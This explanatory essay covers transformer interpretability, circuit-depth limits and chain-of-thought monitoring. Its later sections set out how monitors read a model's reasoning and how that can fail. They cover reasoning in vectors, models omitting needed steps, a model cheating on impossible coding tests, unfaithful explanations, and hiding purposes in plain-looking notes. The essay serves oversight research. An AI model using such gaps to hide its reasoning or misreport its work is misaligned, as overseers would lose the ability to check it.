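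When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described the method taught in school: add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. They traced the answer 95 in this conversation too and found the same features as before, with no sign of a carrying step.

Lindsey and colleagues think the mismatch arises because Claude learned the two abilities separately. It learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, while training on predictions produced the circuit that does the adding. On this view, Claude's explanation is another output with its own mechanism, and needn't describe how Claude produced the answer. This is a single example, so it doesn't show how often models misdescribe themselves. Claude also gave this explanation after answering. Reasoning written before an answer can affect that answer, so its reliability is a separate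 question.

Checking whether the explanation was sensible could not have revealed the mismatch, because the explanation describes a correct way to add. Looking at mistakes might not have helped much either, because both methods can produce the same wrong answer. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, and so does estimating the sum at 88 and then picking the nearest number ending in 5.

Ameisen and colleagues tested the two paths by suppressing features inside Claude. When they suppressed the features for the 6 in 36, the last-digit path weakened, the size estimate stayed mostly intact, and Claude answered 98. This fits the account, since 9 + 9 ends in 8. But when they suppressed the features for the 9, Claude answered 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. For this reason, they warn against reading too much into the exact numbers.

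Better evidence comes from a task that doesn't look like addition. The feature for 6 and 9 also activates in academic citations, when Claude has to predict a journal volume's year of publication. Volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared in 1995, and Claude can get the year by adding 36 to 1959. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature for 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, Claude predicted 1998 instead.

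The architecture helps explain why there is a separate feature for a pair of digits. Suppose a single neuron had to respond to every pair of numbers that add up to 5, and to no other pairs. Before the nonlinear function, its input from a and b is a sum, p(a, b) = u(a) + v(b) + constant. It follows that

p(1, 4) + p(2, 3) = p(1, 3) + p(2, 4)

If the neuron responds whenever p is positive, both terms on the left have to be positive. At least one term on the right must then be positive, so the neuron also responds to 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which adds to 5. Ameisen and colleagues conclude that the network needs an intermediate step, which the features for pairs of digits provide.

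### How far to trust the tracing

Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published examples are successes, and even these cover only a small part of what happens in the model. The researchers also label and group features by hand, and they drop features with little influence, which with the usual settings removes about 90% of the features and 20% of the behaviour explained.

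For each prompt, the researchers add the transcoder's errors back so that the replacement gives exactly the same output as Claude. The errors would produce this match whatever the features were, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right. Nobody can interpret the errors, either. The replacement could also reach the same output in a different way from Claude. If one feature in Claude activates a second, which activates a third, a cross-layer transcoder might connect the first directly to the third, since each of its features can write to many later layers.

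The researchers therefore have to change features in the original model and see whether its output changes as predicted. Claude completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the tracing suggested that it first identifies Texas. When the researchers replaced the features for Texas with those for California, Claude answered "Sacramento". This would be hard to explain if Claude had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. Lindsey and colleagues also found a shortcut of this kind, operating alongside the two-step route.

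The method also leaves attention unexplained, because it replaces only the MLP blocks and treats the attention weights as given. In one example, a trick question got Claude to start explaining how to make a bomb, but it stopped after one sentence. The tracing linked the refusal to features that mark the start of a new sentence. When the researchers suppressed these features but kept the attention weights fixed, Claude still refused, only more directly. When they let the attention weights change too, Claude continued with the instructions. The tracing had therefore missed the most important step, which ran through attention.

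Neuronpedia describes how researchers from EleutherAI, Goodfire, Google DeepMind and other groups, working with Anthropic, have begun to replicate and extend the method.

### Designs meant to be readable

Developers could instead train networks that are easier to read from the start. One proposal is the bilinear MLP. Ye and colleagues note that modern language models use gated neurons, which multiply two weighted sums of the input after passing one of them through a smooth function. A bilinear MLP leaves out the smooth function, so each neuron computes

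(x·gᵢ)(x·kᵢ)

Every number in the block's output is then a weighted sum of products of pairs of input numbers. We can calculate these weights once and use them for all inputs, which is impossible with GELU. A model as wide as GPT-2 small would have 295,296 different pairs for each output number, so researchers would still have to find a simpler description.

Multiplication also changes which steps a network needs. If s is the sum of two whole numbers, a bilinear neuron with constants added can compute (s − 4.5)(5.5 − s), which is positive only when s is 5. It can therefore detect a sum of 5 in one step, which the neuron in the previous argument could not do. Gated neurons aren't subject to that restriction either, but the features of an ordinary transcoder are. A transcoder trained to imitate a block with gated neurons might therefore include an intermediate step that the original doesn't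 need. Researchers have to know the architecture of both the model and its replacement to judge whether a traced step is real.

Another approach is to train a transformer in which nearly all the weights are zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which gives researchers fewer paths to follow and makes it harder for the network to spread a feature over many neurons. This lowers performance. An ordinary network of the same size could have the same weights, so the best sparse network can't fit the training data better than the best ordinary one. A network without superposition also needs more neurons. The layer for cooking, football and law would need three instead of two. How much performance a large model would lose has to be measured.

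Neither design explains a model that already exists. For example, a sparse transformer might add 36 and 59 by carrying the 1, but we still wouldn't know how Claude adds them.

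## Depth: what a fixed stack of layers can and cannot compute

GPT-2 small sends every token through twelve layers, whatever the input and whatever weights training produces. This fixed depth could therefore support the conclusion that no network of this design can perform a certain task, which no finite set of tests could establish. Millière and Buckner allowed for inherent limits of this kind when they criticised the redescription fallacy, and theorists have been looking for them since at least 2019.

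### One bit among many

Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an even number of 1s. Flipping any bit changes the answer, so a network has to respond to every bit. Understanding a sentence with many nested negations involves the same task, because each "not" reverses the meaning.

This is difficult for an attention head because its output is a weighted average. Suppose a head gives equal weight to n bits and copies a 1 or a 0 from each. Its output is then the share of 1s, and flipping one bit changes it by 1/n, which is 0.1 for ten bits but only 0.001 for a thousand. With unequal weights, each bit's influence still shrinks as the string gets longer if the head's scores stay between fixed limits −B and B, because the softmax then can't give any position a weight above exp(2B)/n.

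Hahn (2019), in *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models*, proved that flipping one bit in a string of length n changes the final vector of a whole transformer by only about 1/n if its operations are smooth. The second layer averages over n vectors. The flip changes one of them a lot and the others by about 1/n, so the average also changes by only about 1/n. Two long strings that differ in one bit therefore lead to almost the same final vector and probabilities, although one has an even number of 1s and the other an odd number.

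This limits the model's confidence but not its accuracy. A difference of 0.001 between two logits is enough to rank the right answer first, but it makes that answer only 1.001 times as probable as the other. Hahn proved a stronger result for a simplified transformer in which each head reads only the position with the highest score. Fixing a small share of the input bits can make such a network ignore nearly all the rest. He notes that equally strong results for ordinary attention would settle a major open problem in complexity theory.

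A recurrent network, which reads one token at a time and updates a stored state, does not have this difficulty. It can store whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd and switch that value at every 1. Flipping any one bit of the string therefore reverses the final value, however long the string is.

### Possible to compute but hard to learn

In 2022, David Chiang and Peter Cholak found an exception to Hahn's result for ordinary attention. Layer normalisation subtracts a vector's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so it turns (1/n, −1/n) into (1, −1) for any n. It can therefore magnify the tiny difference that one bit makes. In practice, software adds a small constant before dividing, which limits the effect for very long inputs. Still, a transformer with layer normalisation can compute parity in principle, so Hahn's impossibility result depends on leaving out that part of the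 architecture.

Chiang and Cholak nevertheless couldn't get ordinary training to find such a solution. *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) explains why, using a measure called average sensitivity. This is the number of bits in an input that would change the answer if flipped on their own, averaged over all inputs. For n-bit inputs, it is n for parity and 1 for reporting the first bit. For deciding whether most bits are 1s, it grows only as fast as √n.

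Layer normalisation magnifies small errors in the weights as well as small differences in the input. Hahn and Rofin proved that if a wide transformer computes parity, even a tiny random change to its weights will on average ruin its answers once the inputs are long enough. Solutions for parity are therefore isolated points surrounded by much worse networks, which makes them hard to find by training, since training moves the weights in small steps towards lower error. This also explains why a transformer that has learned parity for short strings tends to fail on longer ones, because any slight deviation from an exact solution eventually causes errors as the strings get longer.

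To test this, they trained transformers on strings of 4 to 30 bits and measured how much random changes to the weights affected the output. For parity, the effect grew with the length of the string. For three less sensitive tasks, it was orders of magnitude smaller and hardly grew. They also trained a transformer to write down the parity so far after each bit. Each new result then depends only on the previous result and the next bit, and the network was no longer fragile even at lengths of around 300.

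Someone who studied only outputs could discover that transformers fail at parity and that recurrent networks learn it easily. Hahn and Rofin's account explains the difference, though with gaps. The theorem concerns the limit of very long inputs and covers only encoders, in which every position can attend to later ones, so strictly it doesn't apply to GPT-2 small. It also describes which solutions exist, not how training reaches them.

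### The class TC⁰

We can get a more general limit by treating a forward pass as a circuit, which in complexity theory is a graph of simple operations called gates. A circuit's depth is the length of its longest path from input to output. TC⁰ is the class of problems that circuits can solve when their depth stays the same as the input grows and their number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Each gate in these circuits can read any number of bits and checks whether at least, or at most, k of them are 1s.

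Parity is in TC⁰. For four bits, the answer is yes if there are exactly zero, two or four 1s. One gate can check for at least two 1s, another for at most two, and a third can combine these to detect exactly two. Other gates do the same for zero and four, and a final gate checks whether any test succeeded. Longer strings need more gates but no more depth, so the limits of TC⁰ don't explain why parity is hard for transformers.

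Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer can solve only problems in TC⁰ if the numbers inside it have at most about log n bits, where n is the number of input tokens. That is enough to identify any position in the input. For GPT-3, which accepted 2,048 tokens, it is 11 bits.

A fixed-depth circuit can compute each part of a layer. Attention adds up n numbers, which TC⁰ circuits can do. An MLP block works on one vector at a time. A vector with a fixed number of entries of log n bits each has at most nᶜ possible values for some constant c, so a lookup table of polynomial size could replace the block. Stacking a fixed number of layers therefore gives a circuit of fixed depth, whatever the weights are. With 768 entries, c is at least 768, so the table would be enormous, but TC⁰ allows circuit size to grow as any fixed power of n. Real transformers can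 probably compute much less than TC⁰ circuits can.

The limit arises because a transformer processes all the positions in a text at once, which also makes it fast to train on large amounts of data. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any equally parallel architecture will have similar limits. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) reports that essentially all known results about transformers without a chain of thought still place them inside TC⁰.

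### Tracking five objects

We can draw a conclusion about a particular task from this only if the task is outside TC⁰. The usual example is tracking five objects while someone swaps them.

| Instruction | Objects in places 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Start | 1 2 3 4 5 |
| Swap places 1 and 3 | 3 2 1 4 5 |
| Swap places 3 and 5 | 3 2 5 4 1 |
| Swap places 2 and 4 | 3 4 5 2 1 |

The order of the swaps matters. Doing the second swap before the first would give 5 2 1 4 3 instead of 3 2 5 4 1. With a light switch, by contrast, we only need to count the presses.

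We can combine neighbouring swaps into a single rearrangement, then combine neighbouring rearrangements, and so on, instead of making the swaps one at a time. This takes three rounds for eight swaps, ten for a thousand and twenty for a million. A network with a fixed number of layers would have too few for a long enough list of swaps, but that proves only that this method fails, and there might be a faster one.

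Nobody has proved that there is no fixed-depth shortcut for tracking five or more objects through any number of swaps. The argument against one relies on the conjecture that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, where NC¹ is the class of problems that circuits with two-input gates can solve if their depth may grow in proportion to log n. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) explains that tracking five or more objects is NC¹-complete, which means that any problem in NC¹ can be converted into it. If a fixed-depth circuit could track five objects, the two classes would be the same. Most complexity theorists think they are different, but no one has proved that even one problem solvable in polynomial time lies outside TC⁰. Shortcuts are known to exist for four or fewer objects.

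Many ordinary tasks contain this problem. In *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024) give the example of five friends who trade coins. They also prove that following a chess game is just as hard as this problem when each move is written only as its starting and final squares. The same kind of task may be easier when worded differently.

A model can get around the limit by writing out the arrangement after each swap. It writes 32145, then 32541, then 34521. Each arrangement depends only on the previous one and the next swap, so producing it takes a fixed number of layers however long the list is. For n swaps, the model makes at least n passes through its layers.

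A written token carries a result from the top of the stack back to the bottom. The keys and values stored from earlier passes can't do this, because each layer can read only what the layer below computed at earlier positions. The longest chain of computation without a readable step such as a written token is called opaque serial depth, and people who oversee models can use it as a measure.

### What longer chains and deeper stacks add

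How much a chain of thought helps depends on its length. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) proved most of the results in this table, where n is the length of the input.

| Tokens written before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most what a computer can do with enough memory to store a few positions in the input |
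| About n | Everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can do, including tracking five objects |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time |
| No limit | Anything a computer can compute |

They couldn't identify a concrete problem for which about log n tokens would help. For the longer chains, they construct a transformer that simulates one step of a computer with each token it writes. The construction uses idealised attention, which divides its weight equally among some positions and ignores the rest, and a slightly more general form of layer normalisation. It shows that suitable weights exist but doesn't show that training would find them. They add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps is probably impractical.

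The alternative is to add layers. In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal show that a transformer can simulate any finite-state machine, and decide whether two points in a graph are connected, if its number of layers grows in proportion to the logarithm of the input length. Under standard conjectures, no fixed number of layers can do either for inputs of every length. Doubling the input length requires only a constant number of extra layers, so a fairly deep model might handle inputs of practical length.

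A looped transformer gains depth without more weights by running the same block of layers repeatedly. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this removes the limit only if the number of loops grows with the input. The same applies to models that feed a hidden vector back in instead of a written token. Filler tokens, such as a row of dots, can't replace a chain of thought on these tasks because they add positions but not depth.

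### Recurrent and state-space models

A recurrent network can track five objects with a single layer because it updates its state once for every token. The drawback is that it has to process the tokens one after another, which makes training slow. State-space models such as S4 and Mamba also update a state, but use a simpler rule that allows faster training:

hᵢ = Aᵢhᵢ₋₁ + Bᵢxᵢ

Here xᵢ is the current input, hᵢ is the state, and A and B are matrices. Merrill and colleagues proved that S4 and Mamba are also limited to TC⁰, although they look as if they should be able to track objects. A is the same at every step in S4, while in Mamba it can change but is diagonal, so each number in the state is multiplied only by its own factor. A circuit of fixed depth can multiply these factors together without going through the steps in order.

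Swaps require a matrix that moves numbers between places. For two places, the matrix has rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and it turns (h₁, h₂) into (h₂, h₁). Merrill and colleagues built a version of S4 in which each input token can select any matrix, and proved that one layer is then enough.

They also trained the different architectures on sequences of rearrangements of five objects, using only the 60 rearrangements that an even number of swaps can produce. One layer was enough for the recurrent network and the modified S4 at every length they tried. The transformer, S4 and Mamba needed more layers as the sequences got longer. This is the kind of controlled comparison that Baroni's view of architecture requires. It also shows that we can't work out what a model can do just from knowing that it is "recurrent", because that depends on how it updates its state.

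The transformer, S4 and Mamba also needed more layers for longer sequences in a second task with 60 possible results. This fits the theory less neatly, because circuits of fixed depth can solve that task. These architectures might be unable to represent such a circuit, or training might fail to find it.

### From limits to actual failures

Strictly, the TC⁰ bound has no consequences for GPT-2 small, because the model accepts at most 1,024 tokens and a large enough circuit of fixed depth can handle any finite set of inputs. Universal approximation theorems likewise assume that the network can be as large as needed. Merrill and Sabharwal acknowledge that transformers might easily solve these problems for short inputs. The TC⁰ bound also applies only to exact solutions, so a model that fails on a few rare inputs would not contradict it.

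On the second point, He and colleagues cite a proof that, for random sequences of the 60 rearrangements, fixed-depth circuits do no better than guessing once the sequence is long enough. This too depends on TC⁰ ≠ NC¹, because otherwise a fixed-depth circuit could always give the right answer.

He and colleagues trained small transformers to track these rearrangements in one pass, giving them the correct result at every position during training. Two-layer models could track about 8 steps, four-layer models about 30, and eight-layer models about 110. Longer sequences didn't change these numbers much. Four-layer models that learned to write down every intermediate result were always right for sequences of up to 128 steps. When the researchers replaced the written results with filler or random tokens, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing.

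These results match the theory well, but some other failures occurred because training didn't find a solution that the architecture allowed. On the task with a known shortcut, models without a chain got only 25% right at 128 steps. They had learned the part of the answer they could get by counting and guessed the rest. In another experiment, the models wrote down only some of the intermediate results, at regular intervals, so each pass had to combine several steps. They did no better than chance. A four-layer model can track about 30 steps in one pass, so a lack of depth can't explain why it fails to combine two or three.

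The same distinction matters for large language models. In 2023, Merrill and Sabharwal cited evidence that ChatGPT and GPT-4 couldn't solve reasoning problems inspired by these theorems, which seemed to support the view that the architecture caused the failure. He and colleagues recently gave a problem of this kind to Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The prompt described an object with 60 possible orientations and listed how each rotation changed each orientation. The model had to name the object's orientation after a series of rotations.

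With its full chain of thought, Qwen3-32B was right 62% of the time after four rotations and 29% after eight. For longer series, no model exceeded 7.5%. Without a chain of thought, no model exceeded 3% at any length.

The bound doesn't explain either failure, although He and colleagues present the results as confirmation of their theorems. Two-layer networks trained for the task can track eight steps in one pass, so four steps can't be too many for a model as deep as Qwen3-32B. Without a chain of thought, the models did just as badly on two other tasks for which shortcuts exist. With a chain of thought, the theoretical limit no longer applies, but the models still usually failed after eight rotations. They may have had trouble using the long list of rotations, or they may never have learned a reliable procedure. He and colleagues didn't test the largest commercial models, which might do much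 better.

Attributing a failure to the architecture therefore requires a theorem about the task, along with evidence that the input is long enough for the limit to matter and that the failure persists even under the most favourable training. The small transformers' failures on long sequences meet these requirements, but Qwen3's failure on four rotations does not.

Nobody knows how much school and competition mathematics a transformer can do in a single pass. Replacing the chain of thought with filler reduced Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 82 percentage points on problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition. On MATH-500, another set of mathematics problems, four models lost between 52 and 60 points. These models clearly rely on their written reasoning, but a transformer trained to answer in one pass might be able to solve some of the problems.

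### How trained models use their layers

A model can also have more depth than it uses. *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Csordás and colleagues, who found that the second half of a language model's layers adds much less to the residual stream than the first half, and that skipping later layers affects predictions less than skipping earlier ones. They found no evidence that models use later layers to combine intermediate results when a question requires several steps. Hu and colleagues found no systematic difference in depth use between easy and hard tasks.

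Both studies averaged over all the tokens in an answer, many of which may be easy to predict. Curth and colleagues instead used questions with one-word answers and controlled the number of steps. In one of their stories, John is Michael's son and Elizabeth is John's sister. The last sentence stops just before stating Elizabeth's relationship to Michael, and the next word should be "daughter". Longer stories required the model to combine up to ten relationships.

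The first test used the logit lens, which treats the vector after each layer as if it were the final one and calculates which word it favours. In every model, words for family relations became likely about two-thirds of the way through the layers. In several of the larger models, including Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the right answer began to emerge several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones. Most smaller models showed no difference, but they also did badly at the task.

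The logit lens shows when an answer becomes readable, which may be later than when the model computes it. Curth and colleagues therefore also used a form of causal tracing. They changed one relationship in a story, then restored the original vector at a single layer and position to trace when information about the relationship reaches the end of the text. Models generally used more layers to combine information in longer stories, but the evidence is limited, with at most 30 stories for each combination of model and length. GPT-2 and Pythia models trained specifically on this task adapted their use of depth more clearly, especially if they didn't have to preserve their general language ability.

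Phi-4-Reasoning's outputs gave a misleading picture of what it had computed. On stories with ten relationships, the right word ranked first up to 50% of the time in the intermediate layers, but only 10% of the time in the final output. The top-ranked output was often a fill-in blank instead, perhaps because the model had been trained on questions in another format. A tester who saw only that top-ranked output would conclude that the model could hardly do the task.

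These measurements do not explain why additional layers help. Raj and Reddy (2026) propose in *When Does Depth Matter For In-Context Learning?* that depth helps when the result of one layer affects what information the next layer should collect. In their setting, a network has to infer hidden numbers from examples in its input, and attention can collect only a limited amount of information in total. They compare collecting all of it in one layer with collecting it over several.

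If the hidden numbers follow a normal distribution, the early results don't affect which measurements are most useful later, so several layers do no better than one layer that takes the same number of measurements. Several layers can do better if the numbers have a tree structure. A tree with three levels of branching has seven branching points, but each case passes through only three. A three-layer network can measure the first branching point, then use each result to choose the relevant point at the next level. A one-layer network limited to three measurements has to choose them all in advance, so it often measures points that the case doesn't pass through.

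An induction head works similarly, since the first layer's results determine where it attends. On this account, depth might matter little for many ordinary predictions but still be essential for some. Raj and Reddy tested their theory on small transformers with a simplified form of attention, but nobody has yet shown that the theory predicts which tasks need the later layers of a large language model.

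## How architecture decides how much reasoning appears in text

A standard transformer can pass a result from a late layer back to an early one only by writing it out as text, as it does when it lists each new arrangement of the swapped objects. GPT-2 small can't perform more than twelve layers of computation in a row without outputting a token, however long the text is.

If a task needs more sequential steps than a transformer can perform in one forward pass, the model has to write some of its intermediate results in a chain of thought. Korbak and colleagues argued in 2025 that this gives people a chance to check a model's reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Reading a chain of thought is a form of output-only analysis, but the architecture determines how much reasoning the text can leave out. Even someone who studies only a model's outputs therefore has a reason to learn about its architecture.

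### Counting the steps between readable tokens

The number of layers is a crude measure of how much a model can compute without writing anything, because it is unclear what counts as a layer. Normalisation could be a separate layer or part of another one, and an attention block does more than a single multiplication. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) instead counts the steps in a circuit, which is a graph of simple operations. Each operation either combines two numbers, for example by adding or multiplying them, or applies a function such as ReLU to one number.

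A network's depth is the length of the longest path from input to output in the shallowest circuit that computes the same function. A limit on the circuit's size excludes lookup tables like the one in Block's machine. For a language model, we also mark the points that a person can read, normally the tokens. Opaque serial depth is the greatest depth of any stretch of computation between one readable point and the next.

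Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a small network that has one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU neurons each, and one output. Adding four numbers takes two steps, because we can calculate a + b and c + d at the same time and then add the results. Adding n numbers takes log₂ n steps, rounded up.

| Part of the network | Multiply by weights | Add up | Apply ReLU | Steps |
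|---|---|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Output | 1 | 2 | 0 | 3 |

The total is 9. The four neurons in a layer work in parallel, so their steps count only once. Doubling the width to eight neurons per layer would add one step to each of the two sums, for a total of 11. Adding a third hidden layer of four neurons instead would raise the total from 9 to 13. Widening the network therefore adds many weights but little depth.

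This figure is an upper bound, since another circuit might compute the same function in fewer steps, and finding the shallowest one is probably infeasible. But calculating the bound requires only the architecture, so a developer can do it before training starts. For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the following bounds by hand, where T is the number of tokens in the text.

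| Model | Bound | At the maximum length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. The length of the text also has little effect on the bound. Doubling it adds 20 steps for the largest model, because attention has to add up twice as many terms.

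Brown-Cohen and colleagues also wrote a program that calculates such bounds in seconds. Its results for Gemma 3 are about 28% higher than those calculated by hand, because it misses some shortcuts. The researchers used the program to argue that mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, probably have less depth than ordinary ones. It gave 4,096 for one such model with 28 layers and 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B. But they didn't compare the 28-layer model with an ordinary model with the same number of layers, and a later calculation with the program gave a higher bound for a mixture-of-experts model than for an ordinary one. Gemma 4 26B A4B, which uses about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters per token, got 21,235, while Gemma 4 31B got 13,750.

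### Recurrence, loops and reasoning in vectors

A token can carry much less information than the vector used to choose it. In GPT-2 small, for example, a choice among 50,257 tokens can convey at most 16 bits, whereas the final vector of 768 numbers takes up more than 24,000 bits. This gives developers a reason to pass on the vector instead of a token. Hao and colleagues proposed a design called COCONUT in 2024 that feeds the model's final vector straight back into the first layer, so information can return from the last layer to the first without becoming text.

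The table shows how fast Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bounds grow for different designs. L is the number of layers, D the width, T the number of tokens and C the number of reasoning steps the model performs in vectors. The last column gives values for an invented example with L = 50, D = 4,096, T = 16,384 and C = 1,000. The formulas leave out constant factors, so only large differences between the values in that column are meaningful.

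| Design | Growth of opaque serial depth | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with a readable chain of thought | L(log T + log D) | 1,300 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | about 197,000 |
| Transformer that reasons in vectors | C × L(log T + log D) | 1,300,000 |

If a model can also store vectors in a permanent memory, read them later and write new ones, L, T and D no longer set any limit, because each new vector can build on all the unreadable computation that went into earlier ones.

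The formula for recurrent networks overstates the depth of some models called recurrent. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, point out that Mamba can also calculate each new token from all the earlier tokens in parallel. A Mamba model is therefore only moderately deeper than a similar transformer, which fits Merrill and colleagues' proof that its state updates don't take it beyond TC⁰. Kimi-K3, a recent open model, uses a more complicated update rule, and its depth increases somewhat more.

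Looped transformers, also known as models with recurrent depth, run some of their layers several times before producing a token. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a four-layer model that runs its second and third layers three times. The data pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the model has the same depth as one with eight separate layers. But it has fewer weights to store knowledge in, so looping is usually less useful than adding separate layers.

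Sheffield and colleagues describe a small change to this design in which layers at different depths share their stored keys and values. An early layer could then read what a late layer computed at the previous position, and the unreadable path would get longer with every token. To judge how much reasoning a looped model can leave out of its text, we therefore have to know how many times the loop runs and which results later positions can read.

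### What counts as a readable step

All these figures depend on which points we mark as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave this choice to the user, but they suggest either testing whether people can answer questions about a model's reasoning from what is there, or considering what training rewarded. Sheffield and colleagues, who did their work at Redwood Research, turn the idea about training into a definite rule. They count a token as a readable step if it meets these conditions:

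- The model first learned to produce such tokens by imitating material that people understand, including code, images and audio.
- Developers haven't added new outputs without a human meaning, such as vectors, invented symbols or blends of several tokens.
- Developers haven't modified the model to use its tokens as a code for some other kind of data, such as its own activations.

Training also mustn't send error signals from later steps back through the tokens as if the tokens were continuous numbers. Ordinary training doesn't do this, because the random choice of a token interrupts the signal.

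Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth. They also allow more powerful operations, namely any function that turns two 32-bit values into one, and limit the circuit to 10²⁶ of them. For Gemma 3 1B, the 22 layers that attend only to nearby tokens contribute 73 steps each, the four that attend to the whole text contribute 79 each, and choosing a token takes 32:

22 × 73 + 4 × 79 + 32 = 1,954

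This is less than half the 4,490 calculated for the same model, so a depth figure means little unless we know the method behind it. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend that companies report depth as a multiple of the depth of a publicly known model. By their rough formula, GPT-2 small has a depth of about 800. If it took a thousand reasoning steps in vectors, its depth would be about 800,000.

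NLS depth doesn't reflect most of what happens after a model's initial training. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, could turn its chain of thought into gibberish without changing its NLS depth, and so could penalties for long reasoning. Training a model to do several written steps in a single pass reduces how much of its reasoning appears in the text but also leaves its NLS depth unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues accept this because they want a measure that people can apply before training, when nobody knows what the chain of thought will look like.

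NLS depth can also count steps that hardly matter. DeepSeek-V4-Pro repeats a normalisation procedure often enough to add 12,200 steps. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't do any reasoning worth worrying about, and Sheffield and colleagues call the result a flaw in their definition. They also worry about models with very deep hidden reasoning switching from exchanging text to exchanging vectors, a change that NLS depth might not reflect.

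These problems are small compared with the differences the measure is meant to detect. No open model with a readable chain of thought exceeds an NLS depth of 17,000. Their depth has grown roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters they use per token. Sheffield and colleagues estimate that depth will double only every three to four years if training compute keeps growing fivefold each year. Reasoning in vectors instead of text could increase depth a thousandfold at once.

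### Measuring what a reader can tell

A model may use much less depth than its architecture allows, so researchers also test how informative its text is. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 tests of how well a monitor, typically another language model, can work out what a model is doing. Some tests change the prompt, for example by adding a hint, and check whether the monitor can tell why the answer changed. Others use mathematics problems that require particular theorems and check whether the monitor can identify the steps the model took. The rest use tasks whose results reveal what the model did. For example, if a programming task is impossible but the model's code passes the checks, the model must have cheated, and the monitor has to find evidence of this.

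In almost every test, monitors did much better when they could read the chain of thought than when they saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer chains of thought were generally more informative. Two large reinforcement learning runs did not make monitoring substantially harder, though OpenAI warns that much larger runs might.

OpenAI also trained models of different sizes and compared them at similar levels of capability. A small model that reasoned at length was nearly as capable as a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor. This may be because a larger model does more computation for each token, so more of its reasoning can happen in its activations. If so, monitorability could decline as transformers grow, even without a new kind of architecture. However, OpenAI trained each model only once, and one of them didn't fit the trend well.

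OpenAI later published datasets and code for its tests, and Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, adapted them to Google's DiffusionGemma, which has a very different design. It starts with a block of random tokens and revises the whole block up to 48 times, rather than writing one token after another. Between revisions it passes on the current tokens and, for each position, a vector that blends the embeddings of all the candidate tokens.

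If we treat everything between revisions as unreadable, DiffusionGemma's opaque serial depth is at most 608,016, or 28.6 times the bound for the corresponding Gemma 4 model. The bound falls to 23,571, or 1.1 times the Gemma 4 bound, if we treat all of that as readable. We can't tell from the architecture which figure to use, so Engels and colleagues examined the vectors between revisions. When they removed all information about tokens with a probability below 3%, the model did as well as before on tests of coding, mathematics and science. Over 85% of the remaining tokens were the same as the final text at that position or nearby, or similar in meaning, so the vectors mostly contained guesses about what the model was going to write.

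DiffusionGemma also did about as well as Gemma 4 on the monitorability tests. This may be partly because it writes long answers in blocks, finishing each before it starts the next. Still, the final text can omit a step that the model needed. Engels and colleagues asked it to continue a number sequence but to write "Gold" in place of any final digit 3. It sometimes wrote the 3 first, used it to calculate the next numbers, and only then replaced it, so the 3 did not appear in the finished answer.

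Sheffield and colleagues still count DiffusionGemma as a high-depth model, because nobody trained its vectors to be human-readable. They doubt that methods for interpreting vectors will keep working as models grow. Engels and colleagues also warn that their result depends on DiffusionGemma's design and training, and that extensive reinforcement learning could make the vectors harder to read. The two groups mainly disagree about whether evidence from a trained model should change how we classify its architecture.

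### Why a necessary chain of thought can still mislead

Low opaque depth limits how much a model can work out without writing anything, but it doesn't make what the model writes true. Many decisions take very few steps. Suppose a user asks which of two laptops to buy and mentions that she likes the first. A model could choose the first laptop in a single pass because of that remark, then write a readable paragraph that wrongly gives battery life as the reason. Claude's account of carrying the 1 shows that a model can describe a method it didn't use, although Claude gave that account after answering.

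For a long task, some intermediate results have to appear in the text, but a result can be useful without revealing what it is for. *Astra is hard to monitor* compares this to a revolutionary who keeps a notebook that the secret police will read. He can write down the train times he needs without saying why he needs them. A chain of thought may therefore contain every number the model used and still not explain its behaviour.

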